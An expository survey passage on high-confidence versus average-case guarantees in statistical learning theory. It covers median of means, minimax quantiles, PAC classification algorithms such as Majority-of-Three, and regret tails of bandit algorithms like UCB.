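The average of a block with m = n/k observations has a standard deviation of at most σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. On average at most a quarter of them do, and the blocks are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that half or more do to e^(−k/8), which is at most δ. Putting m = n/k and k = 8 log(1/δ) into 2σ/√m gives

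|median of means − μ| ≤ σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.47, less than half the sample mean's 1.0. (There are 56 blocks of 17 or 18 observations, and the uneven split raises the limit to 0.49.) In the one-in-a-million example, a single extreme value changes the mean of only one block, so the median stays at 0.

The table compares the guaranteed errors for n = 1,000 and σ = 1.

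| Confidence | Sample mean | Median of means | Sample mean if the data are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 99.99% | 3.16 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

No estimator can guarantee an error smaller than the one in the last column for all distributions with bounded variance. These include normal distributions, for which the sample mean is optimal at every confidence level, even among estimators that rely on the data being normal.

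The median of means has a better guarantee than the sample mean only above a confidence of about 99.4%. It is also less precise on well-behaved data. For large samples from a distribution with a finite third moment, its variance is about 57% higher than the sample mean's (a factor of π/2) when the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. The constant 32 is far from optimal. According to *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025), an estimator by Lee and Valiant approaches the optimal constant, which would reduce 0.47 to about 0.12, but only in the limit of large samples and small δ.

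The number of blocks depends on δ, so a user who wants 99% confidence computes a different estimate from one who wants 99.99%. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) cites a proof that, when finite variance is the only assumption, any estimator with errors of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) must depend on δ. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if the third moment is also finite, a number of blocks proportional to √n works for a wide range of δ at once.

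### The minimax quantile

Ma and colleagues turn the comparison into a general standard for statistical problems. Fix δ. For each estimator, find the distribution under which the (1 − δ)-quantile of its loss is highest. The minimax quantile M(δ) is the lowest value that any estimator can achieve:

M(δ) = min over estimators of { max over distributions of the (1 − δ)-quantile of the loss }.

Replacing the quantile of the loss with its mean in the definition of the minimax quantile gives the minimax risk. For estimating a mean under squared error, the minimax risk is σ²/n, and the sample mean attains it. But for small δ, the sample mean's worst-case quantile is of order σ²/(nδ), while the minimax quantile is of order σ² log(1/δ)/n. Someone who considered only the minimax risk would have no reason to look for an estimator like the median of means.

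The minimax risk is sometimes uninformative. Suppose each observation has a 10% chance of being corrupted, and a corrupted observation can take any value. With ten observations, the probability that all of them are corrupted is one in ten billion. When that happens, the estimation error can be arbitrarily large, so the minimax risk is infinite and every estimator is minimax optimal. The minimax quantile is finite over a broad range of δ, so it can still distinguish good estimators from bad ones.

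Judging estimators by a quantile of the error also removes the arbitrary choice between squared and absolute error. The 99% quantile of the squared error is the square of the 99% quantile of the absolute error, so an estimator that is minimax for one is minimax for the other. With means, an estimator that is minimax for squared error may not be minimax for absolute error.

The two standards are linked by the inequality

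minimax risk ≥ δ · M(δ),

which holds because a loss of at least M(δ) on a fraction δ of samples contributes at least δ · M(δ) to the average. For the mean at δ = 0.25, normal data already force M(δ) up to 1.32σ²/n, so the minimax risk must be at least 0.33σ²/n. The true value is three times as high, so the conversion gets the order right and loses a constant. Other researchers have extended minimax quantiles to algorithms that collect data as they run.

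### Linear regression

In linear regression, the predictor is a weighted sum of d inputs, and ERM with squared error is the method of least squares. *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk* (El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu, 2024) shows that when the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus independent normal noise with variance σ², least squares has exactly the lowest worst-case quantile risk at every sample size and every δ. Least squares is also best on average in this setting, so the same method is best by both criteria. With normal noise, it also has the lowest worst-case quantile risk for other symmetric, strictly convex error functions that meet mild conditions, such as the fourth power of the error.

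For squared error, the quantile risk is of order

σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n

once n is large enough. The number of inputs and the confidence level add up instead of multiplying, so high confidence is cheap. With 20 inputs and a large sample, the excess risk of least squares averages 20σ²/n. It stays within 31σ²/n on 95% of training draws and within 45σ²/n on 99.9%. Markov's inequality would give only 20,000σ²/n at 99.9%.

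As with corrupted observations, the average can be infinite even when the quantile is finite. Suppose the only input is an indicator for a condition that 10% of patients have. With 100 training cases, there is a 0.003% chance that no patient has the condition. The data then contain no information about its effect, which could be arbitrarily large. The minimax risk is therefore infinite, but the minimax quantile risk is finite at any confidence level below 99.997%.

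Least squares loses its advantage when the noise can have heavy tails. If the only input is the constant 1, the predictor is a single number and least squares returns the sample mean. The example with one extreme value in a million then applies, and the quantile risk can grow like 1/δ.

El Hanchi and colleagues analyze a robust procedure, min-max regression, for noise assumed only to have bounded variance. It compares each candidate predictor with every rival by summing the differences between their losses on the training cases, with the most extreme differences clipped at a cut-off, and chooses the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. If the inputs have finite fourth moments and the sample is large enough, this procedure is minimax up to a constant and recovers the rate σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n. The constants are loose, with factors of 2 and 1/6428 in one pair of upper and lower bounds,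 so such results show how the risk grows with d and δ but don't help predict its value.

Even with normal data, the standard estimator is not always best. El Hanchi and colleagues found that when the mean is known, the sample variance is not minimax under quantile risk, and they derived an estimator that is.

### The one-inclusion graph algorithm

The gap between average and high-confidence performance also appears in classification, even in the realizable setting, where the labels contain no errors and some classifier in the class is always right. Heavy tails can't cause the gap in classification, because the zero-one loss never exceeds 1.

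The VC dimension d of a class measures its richness. It is the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all classifiers that label at most one point positive has d = 1, because they can label any single point either way but can't label two points positive at once.

In the 1990s, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth designed an algorithm for the best average error in this setting. Given n training cases and a new case, it works as follows:

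1. List every way that classifiers in the class can label the n + 1 points.
2. Draw a graph that joins two of these labelings by an edge if they differ on exactly one point.
3. Choose a direction for every edge, without looking at the training labels.
4. Find the labelings that agree with all the training labels. If only one remains, use its label for the new case. If two remain, they differ only on the new case, so an edge joins them. Predict the label from the labeling that the edge points to.

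Suppose the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 points. The algorithm gets it wrong only if the edge for that point leads away from the true labeling, so the number of points on which it would fail equals the number of edges that leave the true labeling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that some choice of directions has at most d edges leaving every labeling. The expected error is therefore at most

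d/(n + 1).

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the known upper bound on the algorithm's average error is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1.

### The refutation of Warmuth's conjecture

The best error that any algorithm can guarantee with probability 1 − δ is of order

d/n + log(1/δ)/n.

In 2004, Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm is also optimal with high confidence. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues disproved this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022).

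Their idea is easiest to see with the classifiers that label at most one point yes. The graph of these classifiers on n + 1 points has the all-no labeling in the middle and an edge from it to each labeling with a single yes. Suppose the true classifier labels every point no. The average guarantee allows one edge to point away from the middle, so every set of n + 1 points may contain one point that the algorithm wrongly labels yes when that point is the new case.

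The algorithm's designer can choose where these permitted mistakes go. For example, there could be four equally likely points, numbered 1 to 4, and training sets of two different points. The permitted mistake could then be point 1 in the set {1, 2, 3}, point 2 in {1, 2, 4}, point 3 in {1, 3, 4} and point 4 in {2, 3, 4}.

| Training set | Answers on the two unseen points | Error over all four points |
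|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} | Yes on both | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | Yes on both | 1/2 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} or {3, 4} | No on both | 0 |

The average error on unseen points is 1/3, exactly the permitted 1/(n + 1). But all the mistakes come from two training sets, and the classifier learned from either one is wrong on every unseen point.

The same arrangement works for any n, with 2n equally likely points. A training set is bad if the algorithm predicts yes on every point outside it. Two bad sets must not fit inside the same set of n + 1 points, because the larger set allows only one mistake. Aden-Ali and colleagues guarantee this with an error-correcting code. They add up the numbers of the points in each training set and group the training sets by the remainder when this sum is divided by 2n + 1. If two sets of n points both fit inside one set of n + 1 points, each leaves out a different point,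 so their sums differ by less than 2n + 1 and their remainders are different. All the sets in one group can therefore be bad at once. The largest group contains at least 1/(2n + 1) of all training sets. With n = 1,000, the learned classifier is wrong on half of all cases for at least one training set in 2,001.

Spreading the bad luck over more training sets makes each of them less bad. If j groups share the permitted mistakes, the chance of a bad training set is about j/(2n), and the error on a bad set is about 1/(2j). For a class of VC dimension d, the general theorem covers δ from a constant times d/n up to a small constant. With probability at least δ, the error is at least of order

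d/(nδ).

Markov's inequality bounds the error by d/((n + 1)δ) with probability 1 − δ, and up to a constant the average guarantee implies no better bound. The theorem as printed gives the probability of an error that high as "at least 1 − δ", which must be a slip, because the average would then be far above d/(n + 1) when δ is small. The proof ends with a probability of at least δ, and Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) restate the theorem that way in *Majority-of-Three*.

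The theorem applies to any class in which one classifier can differ from arbitrarily many others on one point each, such as intervals on a line or half-planes. It does not show that every version of the algorithm is bad. For the classifiers that label at most one point positive, another choice of directions gives a version that always predicts negative on unseen points. This version errs only if the true classifier's positive point is missing from the training data. If that point has probability q, the training data miss it with probability at most e^(−qn), so the error is at most log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the best possible rate. Both versions have the same average guarantee of 1/(n + 1), so a user can't tell from it which one is safe.

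Choosing the directions at random would avoid the large error in this example. According to the proof overview, if each set of n + 1 points gets its permitted mistake at random, the error exceeds the order of log(n)/n on at most about 1/n of training sets. The mistakes have to be coordinated to cause the large error, which suggests that a one-inclusion algorithm built without that aim would usually do better than the theorem's worst case.

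### Majority votes of ERMs

ERM isn't optimal in the realizable setting, either on average or with high confidence. Suppose each classifier labels at most ten of 1,000 equally likely points yes, the correct label is always no, and there are 4,605 training cases. About ten points never appear in the training data. ERM may label up to ten of the missing points yes, since that fits the data perfectly, and its average error is then about 0.9%. The optimal order d/n is 0.22%. In general, ERM's error can exceed the optimal order by a factor of log(n/d) on both measures. The same is true of every algorithm that always outputs a classifier from the class, so an optimal algorithm has to be able to output something else.

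Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, found the first algorithm that matches the lower bound at every confidence level, up to constants. It runs ERM on about n^0.79 overlapping subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Larsen later proved the same guarantee for bagging, a standard technique from 1996 that trains on random samples drawn with replacement from the data. The number of these random samples needed grows only with log(n/δ).

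The simplest candidate is Majority-of-Three:

1. Split the training data into three equal blocks.
2. Run the same ERM algorithm on each block.
3. Classify new cases by majority vote of the three classifiers.

In a 2024 paper, Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that the average error of this vote is of order d/n, which is the best possible order. To see why, let p(x) be the probability that ERM, trained on a random block, gets case x wrong. The vote gets x wrong only if at least two of the three classifiers do, which has probability at most 3p(x)². If each classifier gets a case wrong 10% of the time, the vote gets it wrong only 2.8% of the time.

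After this squaring, only cases with a high p(x) matter much, and they must be rare. If a region of cases has probability q, about nq training cases fall into it, and ERM's average error inside the region is at most of order (d/(nq)) · log(nq/d). So a region where p(x) is about 2^(−i) has probability at most of order i · 2^i · d/n. The vote's error there is at most of order 4^(−i), so the region adds at most order i · 2^(−i) · d/n to the total. These terms shrink quickly as i grows, and their sum is of order d/n. For a single ERM, the region could add order i · d/n, which doesn't shrink as i grows.

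The 2024 paper also gave a high-confidence bound that missed the optimum by a factor of log log, and conjectured that the factor was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

10⁷ · (d + log(1/δ))/n.

In the proof, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy let X be the probability of the cases that two of the classifiers both get wrong. They apply Markov's inequality to X^k instead of X, which gives P(X > e · s) ≤ e^(−k), where s is the k-th root of E[X^k]. They show that s is at most of order (d + k)/n for every k, and then set k to log(1/δ), rounded up.

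The constant is so large that the bound is uninformative at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 146 million. But it settles how the error scales, and shows that one simple algorithm is optimal, up to a constant, on average and at every confidence level. Unlike the median of means, this algorithm doesn't require δ as an input.

Using more data per classifier can make the vote worse if the training sets overlap, because the classifiers are then more likely to share mistakes. Simon had earlier proposed training one classifier on the first block, one on the first two blocks and one on all three. For some classes, the vote of these classifiers has an error of order (d/n) · log log(n/d) with probability at least 2/3.

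Voting also makes the one-inclusion graph algorithm optimal with high confidence. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) runs the algorithm on successively longer initial portions of the data, from half to all of it, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) studies bagging for classifiers that must withstand deliberately altered inputs, and raises the question of whether fewer ERMs would be enough there, as they are in the standard problem.

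### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, even the best classifier in the class has some error rate L\* above zero. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled this case up to constants. The best possible excess risk at confidence 1 − δ is of order

√(L\*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 0.0015 for L\* = 0 and 0.0135 for L\* = 0.1, before multiplying by the theorem's constant of 2 · 10⁸. The algorithm achieves the rate without knowing L\* or δ. It starts from a version of the one-inclusion graph that allows for wrong labels, whose average guarantee is proved by leaving out one case at a time. It then combines rules trained on successive portions of the data to get the high-confidence guarantee.

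ERM is much closer to optimal when labels are noisy. In its bound, the part of the square-root term that comes from d has an extra factor of √log(1/L\*), which is only 1.5 when L\* is 0.1.

### Boosting confidence by splitting the data

An algorithm with a good average can be made reliable without redesigning it. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, analyzes the standard method, which goes back to Schapire:

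1. Set aside part of the data for validation.
2. Split the rest into K blocks.
3. Run the algorithm separately on each block.
4. Keep the predictor with the lowest average loss on the validation data.

Suppose the average excess risk is 0.001 with the full data and inversely proportional to the sample size. At 99.9% confidence, Markov's inequality gives a limit of 1, which is useless. Instead, set half the data aside for validation and split the other half into eight blocks. Each block has a sixteenth of the data, so a predictor trained on it has an average excess risk of 0.016. By Markov's inequality, its excess risk is more than e times that average, about 0.043, with probability at most 1/e. The blocks are independent, so all eight predictors exceed this limit with probability at most e^(−8), or about 0.03%. Otherwise, at least one predictor is within the limit, and the validation data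 must be used to select it or one nearly as good.

This method trains each predictor on a small share of the data, so log(1/δ) multiplies d instead of being added to it. The table shows the resulting limits for d = 10, as multiples of 1/n and without constants.

| Route to the guarantee | Formula | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | d/δ | 200 | 10,000 |
| Splitting the data | d · log(1/δ) | 30 | 69 |
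| Best possible for realizable classification | d + log(1/δ) | 13 | 17 |

Step 4 also adds error, because it compares predictors on validation data. This error is normally of order 1/√n, which would be much larger than an excess risk of order 1/n. Mehta avoids this for exp-concave losses, which include squared error with bounded predictions and outcomes. With these losses, a predictor whose expected loss is close to that of the best predictor must also have similar losses to it on individual cases. This makes the comparison less noisy and keeps the total excess risk at order d · log(1/δ)/n.

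Splitting isn't always worth it. Mehta shows that plain ERM has an excess risk of order (d log(n) + log(1/δ))/n for the same losses. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, that is 72 in the table's units at 95% confidence, compared with 30 for splitting. At 99.9% confidence, ERM has 76 and splitting has 69. At 99.9999%, ERM is better, with 83 compared with 138. Splitting also lowers performance in ordinary runs, because the chosen predictor has usually been trained on much less of the data.

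### From high confidence back to the average

Conversely, a bound that holds with high probability gives a bound on the average. For any nonnegative random quantity X, E[X] is the integral of P(X > t) over all t from 0 upward. Suppose an algorithm's excess risk is at most C(d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, for every δ. Write the excess risk as C(d + W)/n. Then, for every w > 0, W exceeds w with probability at most e^(−w), so the average of W is at most 1. The average excess risk is therefore at most C(d + 1)/n, which is only C/n more than the Cd/n term in the original bound.

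A high-confidence bound also limits the average only if it holds at every δ. The bound for the median of means with 56 blocks covers only δ = 0.001, so it gives no limit on the average.

Converting an average into a tail bound and back loses precision. If a quantity X between 0 and 1 has average 0.01, Markov's inequality gives P(X > t) ≤ 0.01/t. Integrating this bound over t from 0 to 1, with the probability capped at 1, shows only that the average is at most 0.01 · (1 + log 100) ≈ 0.056. Without an upper limit on X, the integral would be infinite.

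### When Markov's inequality doesn't apply

Markov's inequality applies only to nonnegative quantities. Excess risk can be negative if the algorithm may output a predictor outside the comparison class, since that predictor can beat every member of the class. Large negative values on some training draws can then cancel large positive values on others, so a small average implies even less about the tail than it does when excess risk is nonnegative.

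Mehta cites an example by Audibert, for a finite class of predictors and an exp-concave loss. The progressive mixture rule predicts with a weighted average of the predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. Its average excess risk is of order 1/n, but its deviations are of order √(log(1/δ)/n). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the average is 0.0001 and the deviation is 0.015. The deviation can be this large because the excess risk can be negative. If it couldn't, Markov's inequality would limit the excess risk to 0.001 with probability at least 0.9.

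Choosing a single predictor by ERM does not solve the problem, because its average excess risk can be as high as order √(log(N)/n) for a class of N predictors. Audibert's remedy, the empirical star algorithm, runs ERM twice. It first picks a predictor from the class, then searches all weighted averages of that predictor and one other member. For squared error with bounded outcomes, its excess risk is of order (log(N) + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

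## How do bandit algorithms change when rare large regret matters?

A bandit algorithm collects its own training data. If early results make a good option look bad, the algorithm stops trying that option and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret fail in this way about as often as Markov's inequality allows.

### Regret over one run

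A bandit problem has K options, often called arms. In each of T rounds, the algorithm picks one option and receives a random reward from that option's unknown distribution. An option's gap is the best mean reward minus its own. The regret of a run adds up the gap of the option picked in each round. With two options whose means are 0.5 and 0, a run that picks the worse one 80 times has a regret of 40. Lucky or unlucky rewards affect regret only through the algorithm's later choices.

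The best-known algorithm is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, it works like this:

1. Try every option once.
2. Give each option a score, its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 log t/n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option.
3. Pick the option with the highest score, record the reward and return to step 2.

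The bonus is large for options with little data. In the example, the worse option ranks below the better one once its bonus is smaller than the gap of 0.5. With T = 10,000, that takes 2 log(10,000)/0.25 ≈ 74 tries of the worse option, for a regret of about 37.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that if an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, it must try an option with gap Δ at least about (2/Δ²) log T times on average when T is large. The UCB rule attains this limit, and so does Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

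### A chance of order 1/x

Fan and Glynn (2023, *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*) prove that every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins limit has a heavy-tailed regret distribution. For normal and most other continuous reward distributions, the chance that regret exceeds x is of order 1/x, for x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. This holds for every problem in the class, not only the hardest.

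"Order 1/1,000" gives only the power of x, so the actual chance may be several times higher or lower. The theorem shows that log P(R(T) > x)/log x tends to −1, and chances of 20/x and 1/(x log x) both satisfy this.

Markov's inequality gives the matching upper bound. Expected regret is of order log T, so the probability that regret exceeds cT is at most of order log(T)/T. As with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, the average guarantee allows a tail this heavy, and here every algorithm with the best expected regret has such a tail.

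The problem doesn't show up in typical runs. In the example with T = 10,000, regret is usually near 37, with a standard deviation of about 17, but a run that stays with the worse option has regret of nearly 5,000. These runs dominate the higher moments, so the average squared regret grows almost as fast as T, while the square of the average regret grows only like log² T.

### An unlucky start

Suppose the first reward of the best option is y. Its score is then y + √(2 log t), which never exceeds y + 4.29 during 10,000 rounds. If y is below about −4.29, the score stays below zero, while the worse option's average stays near zero, so the algorithm keeps picking the worse option for the remaining rounds. A run of several low rewards can have the same effect.

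Such a first reward is 4.8 standard deviations below the option's mean and has a chance of about 1 in 1.2 million. This is far below 1/T = 1/10,000, so the logarithmic scale gives only a loose estimate at this T. As T grows, the power of T dominates the other factors, because the normal density at a distance of √(2 log T) standard deviations is proportional to e^(−log T) = 1/T.

The opposite mistake, overrating the worse option for most of the run, is much less likely because it requires unusually high rewards over a number of rounds proportional to T, and the chance of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the observed average rewards of the worse options are close to their true means.

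Their proof of the lower limit on the tail uses a change of measure, which means computing a probability in one problem by way of another:

1. Imagine a second problem that differs only in the mean of the best option, which is now some m below zero instead of 0.5.
2. In that problem, the algorithm tries this option only about 2 log(T)/m² times and picks the other one in almost every round.
3. Rewards that are typical for n tries at mean m are less likely in the real problem by a factor of about e^(−n(0.5 − m)²/2).
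4. With n from step 2, the algorithm neglects the best option in the real problem with a chance of at least about T^(−(0.5 − m)²/m²).

The exponent is −4 for m = −0.5, −1.21 for m = −5 and −1.02 for m = −50. It approaches −1 as m falls, and Markov's inequality rules out a tail heavier than that. Regret never decreases during a run, so applying the argument to an earlier round gives the result for smaller x.

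The tail is lighter if rewards have a lowest value that occurs with positive probability. Suppose two options pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and otherwise pay nothing. The worst possible start for the better option is a string of zeros. If its first 18 or so rewards are all zero, which has a chance of about 1 in 260,000, the version of UCB for such rewards stops choosing it for the rest of 10,000 rounds. For these options, the tail exponent is −log(1 − 0.5)/log(1 − 0.4) ≈ −1.36, and Fan and Glynn's simulations match it. The exponent approaches −1 as the two probabilities get closer.

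### Exploring 1 + b times as much

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the bonus. Fan and Glynn replace √(2 log t/n) with √(2(1 + b) log t/n), which makes the algorithm try each worse option about 1 + b times as often. A first reward from the best option now causes large regret only if it is below −√(2(1 + b) log T), and the chance of a regret above x drops to order x^(−(1+b)).

With b = 1, the chance of neglecting the best option falls from order 1/1,000 to order 1/1,000,000, while the leading term of expected regret doubles. Fan and Glynn prove that this increase in regret is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose chance of neglecting the best option is of order T^(−(1+b)) or smaller on every problem must try each worse option, on average, at least (1 + b) times as often as the Lai–Robbins limit requires.

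In the running example, setting b = 1 raises the typical regret from 37 to 74. Even if the chance of failure were as high as 1 in 10,000, failures would add only 0.5 to the average regret, so the extra exploration makes sense only for someone who is averse to large losses or unsure of the reward distribution.

That second reason may be stronger in practice. If the true variance of the rewards is v and the algorithm assumes a variance of 1, the tail exponent is −(1 + b)/v. The table gives the theoretical order of the failure chance at T = 10,000, and the chance that the first reward alone causes a failure, calculated from the example's normal distribution.

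| True variance | Order, b = 0 | First reward alone, b = 0 | Order, b = 1 | First reward alone, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10,000 | 0.00008% | 1/100,000,000 | 0.000000003% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 0.04% | 1/10,000 | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 1/10 | 0.8% | 1/100 | 0.05% |

At a variance of 4, unlucky first rewards alone add about 41 to regret on average, more than the regret of 37 from b = 1. Expected regret then grows at least roughly like T^(3/4) instead of logarithmically.

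Dependence between rewards also makes the regret tail heavier. If a fraction r of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the next reward from the same option, the tail exponent can be as weak as −(1 − r)/(1 + r), or −1/3 for r = 0.5, even when the algorithm assumes the right variance. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, a larger b restored the intended tail in this case too. With independent rewards, a gap of 0.1 and T = 7,000, b from 0 to 0.75 gave exponents close to the predicted −1 to −1.75.

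### Algorithms with exponentially small tails

For any fixed b, the chance of failure still falls only as a power of T. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) require a light tail, meaning that the chance of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as e^(−T^β) for some β > 0. They prove that an algorithm can't have a light tail if its expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every fixed problem.

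A light tail is compatible with a different standard of average performance, though. For each T, find the problem on which an algorithm's expected regret is highest. In the hardest problems, the gap is about 1/√T, too small to detect reliably in T rounds, and no algorithm can keep this worst-case regret below order √T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues reach it, up to a logarithmic factor, by changing only the bonus:

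- The standard bonus is σ√(η log T/n), where σ describes the noise in the rewards and η is a setting.
- The new bonus is σ√(ηT log T)/n.

The new bonus is √(T/n) times the standard one. It is much larger at the start and shrinks faster, so the algorithm explores more early on and less later. It replaces the standard bonus in both UCB and successive elimination, which tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average plus bonus is below another option's average minus bonus.

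The best option is wrongly dropped after n tries of each option only if the noise in the averages exceeds both the bonus and the gap Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise exceeds the bonus with probability at most e^(−T/n) and exceeds Δ with probability at most e^(−nΔ²). The probability of both is at most the smaller of these bounds, which is at most the square root of their product, e^(−(T/n + nΔ²)/2). Since T/n + nΔ² is at least 2Δ√T, the probability of both is at most e^(−Δ√T) for every n. With the standard bonus, the first bound is only a power of 1/T, and the second doesn't improve on it when n is small.

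The chance of regret proportional to T therefore shrinks exponentially in √T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with worst-case expected regret of order √T can have a substantially thinner tail. Underestimating σ changes the constants but not these rates.

The new bonus increases regret on easy problems. Suppose the gap is 0.5, σ = 1, η = 4, and the averages are close to the true means. At T = 10,000, successive elimination drops the worse option after about 590 tries with the standard bonus and about 2,430 with the new one, so the regret rises from about 295 to 1,214. At T = 1,000,000, it rises from about 440 to 14,900.

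The proven bound is informative only for long runs. For two options and the same settings, the formula gives a number greater than 1 for the chance of a regret above 5,000 at T = 10,000, so it doesn't limit that chance. At T = 1,000,000, the bound on the chance of a regret above 500,000 is about 10⁻⁹⁴.

### The three-way trade-off

Between logarithmic regret and √T regret on easy problems, there is a continuous range of choices. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, in *Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, describe it with two numbers. Worst-case expected regret grows like T^α, with α at least 1/2, and expected regret on any fixed problem grows like T^β. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible tails are:

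- On a fixed problem, the chance of a large regret falls like e^(−T^β).
- In the worst case, the chance of a regret above x falls like e^(−min(x/T^(1−α), T^β)).

An algorithm reaches both limits by using the smaller of two bonuses, one proportional to √(T^β/n) and the other to T^α/n. The square-root bonus applies during an option's early tries, and the other applies later.

The limit on fixed problems again comes from the change of measure. The logarithm of the failure chance can fall at most in proportion to how often the algorithm would try the best option if that option were the worse one. The trade-off is the same as with b, but the factor 1 + b now grows with T. For T = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, β = 0.1 multiplies exploration by 4 and lowers the failure chance from order 10⁻⁶ to order 10⁻²⁴. With β = 0.25, the factor is 32 and the chance is of order 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Few users need a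 failure chance that small, so a fixed b or a very small β will usually be enough.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) adds that the best achievable tail depends on whether the algorithm knows the length of the run, T, in advance. If it doesn't, it can't use T to decide how much to explore at the start, and on a fixed problem the probability of regret above x falls at best like e^(−x^β). With β = 0.25, T = 1,000,000 and x = 10,000, the exponent is −10, compared with about −32 when T is known.

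### Simulations of the new bonus

Simchi-Levi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds with normal rewards of variance 1, running each algorithm 5,000 times. With two options whose mean rewards were 0.2 and 0.8, always picking the better one would give an average total of 400. Standard UCB averaged 350 to 390, depending on its bonus, but many runs totaled around 100, the average for always picking the worse option. UCB with the new bonus averaged up to 393, and almost no runs had very low totals.

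The average regret below is for four options with means 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The setting κ = σ√η scales the bonus, and for Thompson sampling it is the assumed standard deviation of the rewards.

| Algorithm | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB | 61 | 51 | 40 | 31 |
| Thompson sampling | 59 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| UCB with the new bonus | 29 | 39 | 61 | 90 |
| New bonus, T unknown | 31 | 40 | 64 | 94 |

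The same κ means different things in different rows, so the fair comparison is between each method's best entry, which is 29 for the new bonus and 31 for standard UCB. The averages are nearly equal, but the new bonus avoids the clusters of runs that got stuck on the second- or third-best option.

The comparison of tails is less fair, because all the standard runs explored too little, which causes heavy tails by itself. For rewards of variance 1, the UCB rule described above corresponds to κ = √2 ≈ 1.41, but the largest value in the experiment was 0.8. The new bonus also does badly at large κ with several options. A refined version divides the bonus by √K and has a worst-case regret of order √(KT log T) instead of K√(T log T).

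### General reward distributions

Fan and Glynn's matching upper and lower limits on the tail cover families of distributions described by a single number, such as normal distributions with a known variance. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the upper limit to much broader classes, including all distributions on a bounded range and all those with a known limit on some moment above the first. Their algorithm scores an option by the highest mean of any distribution in the class that fits the option's data closely enough. It attains the best possible expected regret for the class. When rewards take finitely many values, such as star ratings, its tail matches the lower limit exactly.

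They also show that not every problem in the class with a limited moment has the 1/x tail. In their example, the best option always gives a reward of exactly 1, so it can't have an unlucky start. Other problems in the class may still have the heavy tail.

### The best regret quantile

A different approach is to fix the confidence level first. The previous section defined the minimax quantile, the lowest level that any algorithm's loss can stay within at confidence 1 − δ in the worst case. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making*, extend the theory to algorithms that collect their own data. For two options with normal rewards of variance 1, they prove that the minimax quantile of regret is at least

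√(T log(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))/2).

With T = 10,000, this is 91 at 95% confidence, 166 at 99.9% and 249 at 99.9999%.

The proof compares two problems with the same gap g, in which the options swap places. For any sequence of picks, the regrets in the two problems add up to gT, so at least one of them is gT/2 or more. If g²T/2 is below log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))), the rewards don't contain enough information to identify the real problem with the confidence needed to avoid such a regret. Choosing the largest such g gives the formula. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit of order √(KT log(1/δ)) for K options, and shows how the limit for two options rises if the algorithm receives the rewards only with extra noise added to protect privacy.

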